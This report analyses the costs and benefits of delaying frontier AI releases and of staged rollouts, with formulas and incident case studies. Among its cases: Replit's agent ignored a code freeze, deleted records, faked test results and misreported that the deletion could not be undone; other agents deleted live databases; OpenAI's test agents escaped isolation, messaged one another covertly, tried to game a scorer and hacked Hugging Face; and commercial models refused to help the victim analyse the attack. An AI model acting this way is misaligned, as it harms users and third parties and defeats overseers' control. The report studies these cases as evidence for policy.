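# Delaying Frontier AI Releases: Business Costs, Independent Testing and Coordinated Pacing

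## What can be delayed, and who bears the cost

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Months can pass between the start of training and public release, and the developer or a government can delay the model at several points in between. A delay gives people time to find and fix faults before they do damage, but it also keeps a useful product from users and income from the developer.

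The best-known early case of a delayed release is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would publish only a much smaller version because it feared malicious use. The full model followed nine months later. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, but the laboratories went on training. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that in 2025 the institute gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. By 2026 the demand had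 softened from stopping to slowing. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July that, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted, did not call for a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for "pacing" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### One model from training to sale

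Pretraining is the first step in building a model. The developer has a neural network predict the next word of an enormous body of text and adjusts the network after each error; GPT-2 learned this way from 8 million web pages. Delaying pretraining holds up every later step for that model but leaves the researchers free to do other work. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, monitoring and alignment (the work of making a model's behaviour match human values) and was moving more than 100 others. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used his forecasting group's model to estimate that six weeks without pretraining, while other research continues, delays the arrival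 of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low.

Further training turns the text predictor into a product. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. The developer saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and can test any of them. Pausing this training delays improvement in particular skills, such as coding or hacking, and gives staff time to tighten security around the existing model. 80,000 Hours (2026), an organisation that advises on careers and covers AI risk, described one such pause, in which OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking.

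Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff start using the model, often to build the next one. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months. Delaying this stage holds up the next model, because the new model can't yet write code or run experiments for it, though researchers can still use the previous model. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and in future will wait 14 days before using a new one in AI research.

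In a limited release, the developer opens the model to a chosen group outside the company while everyone else waits. Developers do not always choose this step freely. Fortune (2026) reported that US officials' findings about the abilities of GPT-5.6 forced OpenAI to delay its full rollout and split it into restricted tiers.

Delaying general release, which lets anyone use the model, holds up revenue, ordinary users' access, and evidence that comes only from many people using the model inventively. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) for download, it cannot withdraw the model.

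### What the terms mean

A release delay keeps a finished model from customers for a time, but the developer can still use it internally. ChinaTalk distinguishes this from pacing because capabilities keep growing inside the company during a delay. An opinion piece in Observer also distinguished slowing deployment from slowing development and favoured slowing only deployment, comparing AI to drugs, which laboratories develop freely but cannot sell untested.

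In a staged release, a developer gives a model first to a small or vetted group and widens access as evidence comes in. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the time between stages as an investment in reducing risk, for instance by watching for malicious users. OpenAI used a variant for GPT-2, releasing progressively larger versions to the public. It published a version with 124 million parameters (a network's adjustable numbers) in February 2019, then 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied the model under legal agreements or through a controlled interface.

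In a Cornell University survey, readers rated the credibility of text from the largest GPT-2 model at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that people were discussing misuse on public forums. They found no sign that anyone had built anything, but conceded that they could not observe states or skilled criminals.

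It is much harder to say what the nine months prevented. OpenAI was judging its own policy, and the absence of visible misuse could mean either that the delay worked or that the model was harmless. The delay also did not keep similar models from the public. Students at Brown University published one, and others had released larger models by November, but OpenAI kept to its timetable to give the field a test case. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

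Pre-deployment evaluation is testing a model for dangerous abilities and faults before anyone puts it to use. In an independent evaluation, a body the developer does not control does the testing or checks it. Embedded evaluators are outsiders with lasting, employee-like access to the developer's systems and staff. Testing by itself delays a release only by the days it takes. The delay grows when somebody has to act on a bad result, so its length depends heavily on whether a regulator has blocking power, the legal authority to forbid or revoke a model's use or release.

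A waiting period is a fixed minimum time before a new model may be used for a stated purpose, such as research on its successor. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) lists what a rule-maker has to decide, including whether the wait ends on a date or on a condition, which activity it blocks, and which checkpoint starts the clock. Its preferred rule would bar all internal use except safety testing until a set number of days after the developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. Ten days would be enough at first, perhaps rising to 90. Training could continue during the wait, since banning it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints.

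Pacing is deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Coordinated pacing binds several developers, by agreement or by law. Advocates differ on what pacing means. Amodei describes companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have, so a company that did this work quickly would hardly slow down. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) instead defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level arrives.

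A pause stops an activity for a period. The 2023 letter called for a public and verifiable stop by all key actors, with a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified that other AI research, and systems already on the market, could continue. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. The signatories wanted the time used for shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit, but he objects that there was nothing yet worth testing them on. Companies use "pause" more loosely, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it "paused" the general release of new frontier models, which was a release delay.

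Under licensing, a developer may not train, use or sell a model until an authority agrees, whereas under a blocking power the developer may proceed unless the authority objects. Amodei's proposed law is closer to a blocking power. In the passages Lifland quotes, government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models, and the government could block releases, training and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this power but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

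| What the delay holds up | Who decides | Test result or calendar? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of a finished model (release delay) | The developer, sometimes under government pressure | Either | The developer in sales, customers in lost use |
| Access beyond the first group (staged release) | The developer, sometimes officials | Planned dates, with a review of evidence at each stage | Users outside the first group; the developer in slower sales |
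| First use or release, until testing ends (pre-deployment evaluation) | The developer, or a regulator with blocking power | Test result | The developer; customers if the tests run long |
| Use of a new model to build its successor (waiting period) | The developer or a legislature | Usually the calendar | The developer, in research speed |
| Growth of frontier capabilities (pacing) | Several developers together, or governments | Either: capability thresholds, or a ceiling that rises on a schedule | Frontier developers and the users of later models |
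| All training above a set level (pause) | Developers together, or governments | The calendar, in the 2023 letter | Frontier developers and the users of later models |
| Any step that needs a permit (licensing) | A public authority | Test result | Every applicant, small ones most in proportion to their size |

### Private cost and social cost

A developer that delays a release makes sales later or loses them to a competitor, and its lead shrinks. 80,000 Hours points out that investors and good researchers may also leave, and that the damage could grow as AI takes over more of the research. If OpenAI stopped for a month today, its rivals would get about a month ahead, but a rival whose AI did all the research could gain several months in the same time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from this reasoning, since each laboratory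 might prefer that all slow down but would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called his company's postponements "costly delays". Amodei, who has an interest in the matter, also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that claim for some decisions and rejects it for others.

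The social cost of a delay counts losses to everyone. Users lose the work the model would have done, including any value to them above its price. A sale lost to a rival hurts the developer but costs society little, because the customer still gets a model, though perhaps a worse one. The social benefit goes largely to third parties who never bought the model but could be harmed by it, such as the owner of a network it breaks into. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a worry rather than a measurement. If it came true, the developer would pay for only a fraction of the damage, because a court can make a company pay only for harm that someone traces to it, and only up to the value of its assets.

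Private and social costs can therefore diverge in either direction, so a developer will release a model too early if it ignores harm to third parties, and may release too late if it ignores the benefits users get beyond what they pay. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects such delays. Releasing a model requires filters for dangerous requests, product interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud providers and legal review. This work draws effort away from building the successor, so the leading company may come to prefer keeping its best model to itself. Patel proposes barring developers from using a model to build the next one until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. He answers the objection that some models are too dangerous for the public by arguing that such models are far too dangerous to use for building their successors.

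The delays that hurt a developer most are not always the ones that hurt the public most. Delaying a release while allowing unrestricted internal use burdens users heavily and may leave the developer's research lead intact. A waiting period reduces that lead, though customers may not notice the delay for some time. If all developers wait together, none loses ground to the others, but customers have no rival product to turn to.

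### The two arguments

The case for delay runs as follows.

1. Serious faults remain in frontier models when their developers are ready to release them.
2. Time, or testing by outsiders, finds those faults.
3. The finding changes what is done: the developer repairs, restricts or withholds the model.
4. The harm this avoids exceeds the value that people forgo by waiting.

Therefore the delay is worth its cost.

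The premises form a chain, and a rough formula shows how demanding it is. Let *p* be the chance that a serious fault remains, *q* the chance that the delay brings it to light, and *r* the chance that somebody then acts on it. Let *H* be the harm that the action avoids, beyond what cheaper safeguards would have prevented anyway, and *V* the value forgone. Delay pays when

$$p \times q \times r \times H > V.$$

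If each of the three chances were one half, their product would be one eighth, and *H* would have to be more than eight times *V* to justify a delay. With GPT-2, outside researchers found a route to misuse, but OpenAI still released the full model, and nobody has estimated the harm avoided. A large enough *H* can justify a delay even when the chances are low, which is why people who fear catastrophe will accept a delay that looks wasteful to people thinking about ordinary software faults.

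The case against delay has four premises of its own.

1. Newer models bring real gains to the people who use them.
2. Waiting forfeits those gains.
3. Broad rules cost small firms proportionally more than large ones, and so strengthen the position of established companies (entrenchment).
4. Other means can prevent the harms more cheaply.

Therefore the delay costs more than it is worth.

The claims about gains are relevant only to the size of *V*, which depends on how much better the new model is than those already on sale. A slowdown would leave existing models in service, and 80,000 Hours argues that businesses and researchers are nowhere near exhausting them. Entrenchment is an objection to rules, not to a company choosing to hold back its own product. The strength of the objection also depends on whom a rule covers. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*,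 the law Amodei proposes would apply to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about cheaper means. Liability is the obvious candidate, since a company that must pay for the damage it causes has reason to test without being ordered to. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei wants both liability and regulation and says neither is enough alone. Compensation can work tolerably well for an outage or a data leak that a customer can trace, put a price on and recover from. It works badly when the damage would exceed what the developer could pay or couldn't be undone.

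## What AI incidents cost, and which of them a delay would have prevented

Many businesses have reported accidents with AI tools since 2025, and compensation can handle most of them. Typically the tool deletes a database or stops a service, the owner knows which tool did it, and the data is usually recovered. The more worrying incidents happened while developers were testing their own models, and they harmed companies that had no part in the tests. Few financial figures exist for either kind, so the harm has to be measured by hours of outage, lost records and recovery work.

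### Deleted databases and stalled services

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was trying out Replit's AI agent, which builds software from a user's description by running commands itself. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent changed live systems during a freeze meant to prevent changes, and wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It also reportedly produced fake data and invented test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry.

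The agent's output also included the false claim that the deletion could not be undone. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, returning the system to an earlier saved state, and got his data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. The lasting loss was therefore small, though a more trusting user might have given up on the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered a refund, and SFist (2025) reported that he also announced separate databases for development and live use, and a better rollback. The length and cost of the interruption are not public.

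Whether AI caused the best-known AI-linked outage at a large company is still disputed. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and the agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment. Three employees quoted in the Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) also linked an earlier outage to Q Developer, Amazon's chatbot for programmers.

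Amazon replied that someone had misconfigured the access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It said the damage was limited to one service, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The two accounts can both be true, since an agent can choose a destructive method that loose permissions then allow. Amazon has an interest in clearing a product it sells, and the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. After the December outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review and staff training, which address careless access more than a faulty model.

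In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The same command also deleted the backups that Railway, the company's cloud provider, stored with the database. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some customers had used the software for five years and "literally cannot operate their businesses without us".

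The first reports described months of data as gone, and PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. PocketOS later got the data back, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. But the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries, still lists "significant data loss". Totals compiled from such databases will tend to include reported losses that were later reversed.

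In other cases the owner did not get everything back. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 the newly released Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test copy and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. The developer had given the model unlimited rights.

The Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige* lost its finished season in October 2026, a few weeks before its 22 November premiere, and will now air in 2027. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the files disappeared soon after Mastiff, which produces the show, let an AI agent into its server. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* relays Aftonbladet's account that several hundred days of work were lost and several hundred people would have to help redo it. The raw footage survived.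 The broadcaster, TV4, blamed a failed backup and "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that TV4's programme director did not rule out AI as a cause. Until TV4 or Mastiff publishes more, the case is better evidence of the risk of failed backups than of any risk from AI.

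### What the surveys and counts measure

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), the most often quoted source for the cost of a security failure, put the global average at $4.99 million per breach, 12% more than a year earlier. Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026) reports that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 and interviewed more than 3,550 of their security staff and executives. The organisations came from 16 countries and 17 industries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The American average was $11.5 million. Detecting and escalating a breach, together with lost business, made up 63% of costs.

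IBM (2026) classed one in four malicious breaches as "AI-enabled", 56% more than the year before, and put their average cost at $6 million. Most involved deepfake impersonation or malware made with AI's help, so they were crimes in which the attacker used AI, not failures of a customer's own AI agent. The extra $1 million is a difference between groups of breaches, and AI may not have caused it. If attackers save their better tools for richer targets, these breaches would have cost more even without AI.

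Among organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper controls on access to their AI systems, but the sample can't show how common that gap is among organisations that weren't breached. IBM also reports that breaches cost $1.93 million less at firms that use AI and automation extensively in their defences. Such firms probably have better security in general, so the saving may not all be due to AI, and IBM sells security software. Taken at face value, the survey's figures show that defenders' use of AI saves more per breach than attackers' use of it adds, which weakens any argument for delay that cites only the $6 million.

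The survey covers breaches, so its cost estimates don't include outages that expose nobody's data, like the one at AWS. Its data collection also ended in February 2026, before most of the incidents in this section.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. According to *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, from the Russian outlet РИАМО, Cyera's researchers went through 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies. They recorded real damage in 137 cases, 65 of which were deletions of data. Almost always, the agent had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask before running a dangerous command. Cyera sells protection against such accidents, so it has a reason to find many. Its list includes the AWS outage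 and repeats the 13-hour figure but leaves out Amazon's objection.

The 65 reported deletions over 33 months average about two a month. If each had cost as much as IBM's average breach, which is surely too much for a company like PocketOS, the total would be roughly $10 million a month. Public reports miss most accidents, and if they capture only one in a hundred, the total would be about $1 billion a month. Nobody knows what share they capture, or how many tasks agents completed without incident in the same months. Either way, delaying one new model would avoid only a fraction of the total, because customers would keep using the older agents.

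### Incidents inside developers' own tests

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, on a very hard exam in which some tasks may have no solution. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, and they spent days trying to raise their scores by cheating.

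OpenAI asked two researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what its agents had done. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers 26 June to 13 July. They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. They told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents already had the exam answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own version of the scorer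 did not make the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets. It replaced the affected credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

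Cleaning up cost more than the list of stolen data would suggest. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which summarises a Cloud Security Alliance postmortem, reports that Hugging Face's staff had trouble telling real intrusion code from harmless leftovers of the exam. They rebuilt every system they were unsure about, which came to about a third of the infrastructure. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing time and for complete records of the agents' actions. OpenAI had agreed to neither when Constantin (2026) reported the request on 27 July in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. The sum is about 20 times IBM's figure for the average cost of a breach, but it is an opening demand and a poor guide to what the clean-up cost.

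OpenAI was harmed as well. Its internal service for software packages went down on 4 July because of the agents' activity, and staff had to rebuild it. The company says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. Fortune (2026) described a public-relations crisis that was costing OpenAI millions and might lower its share price when it goes public. Fortune also counted four other services that the agents had breached. OpenAI disputes the extent of these breaches, and The Decoder quoted it as saying it had found no compromise of those platforms or of whole accounts on them. A non-profit has since sued to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

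The idea that liability can replace delay assumes that victims can identify who harmed them. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the two events on 20 July and admitted responsibility on 21 July. If OpenAI had missed that alarm, Hugging Face might never have learned whom to hold liable.

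In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. OpenAI has since disclosed another breach of Australian government data by one of its agents, Digital Trends reported. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Many of those incidents may have harmed nobody, so the count measures how often control fails rather than how much damage results.

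### Which of these a release delay would have stopped

Most of the cases have several causes, and one way to sort them is to ask which single change would have prevented the loss. At PocketOS, Railway let one command erase a volume without confirmation, stored the backups on the same volume, and issued access tokens that worked across test and live systems. If any one of these had been different, the same error by the same model would have done much less damage. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported that Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model. Calling this "excessive permissions granted by the customer" is a little unfair to Crane, since Railway designed the permissions and was encouraging customers to use coding agents.

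Replit is a different case because one company supplied the agent and controlled its access to the database. The product already had the fault when Replit released it, and a test of whether the agent obeyed a freeze would have had a fair chance of finding it. The case of the developer who lost data to Opus 5 falls between the two. Anthropic could test before release whether a model confuses live systems with test systems, but the confusion did so much damage only because the model had unlimited rights.

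| Case | Damage | Recovery | Main cause | Would a release delay have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Records on over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies; length unknown | Rollback restored the data | Product fault detectable before release | Plausibly, if Replit had separated the databases in the meantime |
| AWS, December 2025 | One service in one region; 13 hours, by the Financial Times' account | Service resumed | Excessive permissions; AI's part in dispute | No |
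| PocketOS, April 2026 | Live database and backups; 30-hour outage | Data came back later | Excessive permissions, partly the cloud provider's design | No |
| Opus 5 user, July 2026 | A live database; length unknown | Partial, from backups | Excessive permissions, with a model fault that tests might catch | Perhaps |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Finished season; premiere moved to 2027 | New edit from raw footage | Failed backup; AI's part in dispute | No |
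| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Code on 41 servers, some internal data and credentials | Rebuild of about a third of the infrastructure | Failure in the developer's own tests | No |
| Anthropic and Meta, disclosed summer 2026 | Real systems hacked; extent unknown | Unknown | Failure in the developer's own tests | No |

A delay only postpones an accident unless somebody uses the time to find and repair the fault. If Anthropic had held back Opus 4.6 until the summer, Crane's agent would have been running an older model in April with the same token, and an older model is not obviously less likely to delete things. In the previous section's formula, the harm *H* counts only what cheaper safeguards would not have prevented. For PocketOS, *H* is close to zero, so no plausible chance of detection could justify delaying the model on its account. *H* is larger in the Opus 5 case, because some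 data was never recovered, but to find the fault Anthropic would have had to reproduce one developer's set-up among a huge variety of them.

A release delay would not have prevented the incidents that happened during testing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that did most of the damage as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, so Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in even if OpenAI had delayed its next product by a year. More testing before release might even raise this risk, because each additional test of a model's hacking skill gives it another chance to get out of a poorly isolated environment. The waiting period described in the previous section would not have helped either, because it exempts safety testing, which is what the agents were doing.

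Stopping the tests themselves might well have worked. Agents in training left the first message for one another on 12 May, and by late May an OpenAI team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. The people who handled the outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. They closed the holes they knew about, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Halting the tests at that point for a week or two, until somebody had explained what the agents were doing, would not have affected any customer. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

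The incident gave OpenAI evidence to use in later release decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, was among the models under test, and its agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. By late August OpenAI was holding back its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. Any accident that delay prevents would be a future one that happens while a customer is using a model, perhaps one that can get past the customer's own restrictions.

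### Backups, permission limits and human approval

Backups have the best record for their price. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to correct page numbers in old lecture notes and came back from lunch to find a year of notes and his current syllabus gone. He recovered them from Dropbox, according to *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* in Tom's Hardware. But the copies have to be stored where the agent can't reach them, and someone has to check that they work, as PocketOS and TV4 both learned. Backups also can't recover lost time. PocketOS's customers lost more than a day even though the data survived. Nor do backups help with a leak, because an intruder who has seen a password still knows it.

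Limiting an agent's permissions addresses the cause more directly. Lemkin had told Replit's agent to show him every proposed change before making it, but the agent went ahead anyway. Sergei Zhitinsky, founder of the software company Git in Sky, told РИАМО that a ban stated only in a conversation with a model has no technical force. He suggests that the agent gather data and prepare a plan, a person approve it, and a separate program carry it out. This makes the agent slower and takes some effort to set up, and a small firm may not know that its token grants too much access. A provider can spare its customers that effort by changing the default, as Replit did when it separated the databases. This protects customers whichever model they use, including models already on sale.

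Cyera, which sells security tools, estimates that requiring human approval for irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 company incidents. This assumes that people read what they approve, but someone who has approved many harmless requests may well approve a harmful one without reading it. Requiring approval only for deletions and other irreversible actions keeps the number of requests down, and it costs far less than withholding a model from everyone who uses it safely.

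These measures all depend on the agent staying within the limits people set for it. Even Hugging Face's response depended on having a capable model available. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safety filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. It did in hours analysis that would usually take days. OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its tests and put much more computing power into monitoring its agents' reasoning. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent a repeat as agents improve. If they are right, developers will sometimes have to delay a test until they can contain the model being tested, whatever they decide about selling it.

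## Staged release: how a small first group limits the damage

Besides the backups and permission limits that protect individual customers, a developer can protect many customers at once by releasing a new model to a small group first, so that a fault affects fewer firms before somebody notices it. Withdrawing the model is also simpler at this stage, because a few hundred users can easily return to the previous one, whereas millions might already have built products on the new one. Staging also helps when a model has no fault but is very good at hacking, because it gives people time to repair the systems the model could break into.

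### An update that everyone received at once

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it sent new detection rules to customers' Windows machines, which began to crash. The company withdrew the rules 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the fault had reached 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024). Withdrawing the rules did not repair machines that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of the company's Windows installations to come back online.

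Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated that the outage disrupted 124 Fortune 500 companies, including all the airlines on the list, and cost them $5.4 billion. Parametrix insures firms against outages, and the figure comes from its own model, which leaves out Microsoft and the knock-on losses of other firms. Neowin reported that Parametrix's chief executive told Reuters worldwide losses could reach $15 billion. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, and Gorelick (2024) reported that two other insurance-industry firms also thought most of the damage would be uninsured.

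CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. It skipped these stages for detection rules because it wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. The rules could refer to 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. Every test and four earlier sets of rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never looked for it. One of the new rules required the program to check the missing item, which caused the crash.

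CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) concluded that such rules should go out in stages, with a pause after each to collect data. A first group of a few thousand machines would have shown this fault almost at once. The earlier rules had worked in the field for months, but they never used the broken part, so their record was no evidence that the new ones would work.

### When staging pays

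A simple calculation shows how bad a fault has to be before a staged release is worth the delay. Suppose *N* firms want a new model, and the developer gives it to *n* of them *T* days before the rest. The model has a serious fault with probability *p*. The fault takes *d* days to notice and costs each firm using the model *L* a day until then. If the model has no serious fault, it is worth *g* a day more to each firm than its current model.

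If all the firms start together, the expected loss from the fault is *p* × *d* × *L* × *N*. Staging confines that loss to the first group, so it avoids *p* × *d* × *L* for each of the *N* − *n* firms that wait. Each of those firms also goes without the gain for *T* days. Staging therefore pays when

$$p \times d \times L \times (N-n) > T \times g \times (N-n).$$

The number of waiting firms cancels, which leaves

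$$\frac{L}{g} > \frac{T}{p \times d}.$$

With a 5% chance of a fault, ten days to notice it and a 14-day stage, the right-hand side is 14 divided by 0.5, or 28. Staging is then worthwhile if a faulty model costs a firm more than 28 times as much per day as a sound one earns it. If the new model earned a firm $100 a day, an illustrative figure, the fault would have to cost more than $2,800 a day. With a 1% chance of a fault, the required ratio rises to 140. A shorter stage lowers the ratio, but the stage has to last at least as long as the fault takes to appear. At a 5% chance of a fault, even a ten-day stage requires a ratio above 20.

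This is the general formula for delay from the start of the report, applied to one firm, with the chances of finding the fault and of acting on it both set to one. That is optimistic, and several other simplifications matter:

- Every firm that uses the faulty model suffers. If the fault hits only one firm in a hundred, the ratio for that unlucky firm rises from 28 to 2,800.
- The small group notices the fault as quickly as the whole market would.
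- The loss ends when somebody notices. At CrowdStrike it went on for days afterwards.
- Only users lose money. Harm to anyone else, such as the owner of a network that an agent breaks into, strengthens the case for staging.
- Waiting firms lose the whole gain. If the model is faulty, though, they would have lost some of it anyway when the developer withdrew the model, so the calculation slightly overstates the cost of waiting.

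When a fault keeps causing losses after it is discovered, the whole loss should replace *d* × *L*. By this measure, staging looks cheap for CrowdStrike. If waiting a day for new detection rules cost each of the 500 largest American firms $10,000, the total would be $5 million. If one update in a thousand caused a $5.4 billion outage, the average loss per update would be $5.4 million, so a one-day stage would still be worth its cost. AI models are harder to stage well, since few of their faults crash every machine on the first day.

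### Faults too rare for the first group to meet

Some faults might occur only once in 100,000 firm-days (a firm-day is one firm using the model for one day). In a first group of 10,000 firms, such a fault would appear about once every ten days, and there is about one chance in four that it would not appear at all during a 14-day stage. In a group of 200 firms, it would take 500 days on average to appear. Even then, a single accident may not be enough to reveal the fault, because it can look like the customer's mistake, as several of the database deletions did at first. Among a million firms, the same fault would occur about ten times a day, and the developer would have a pattern to investigate by the first evening.

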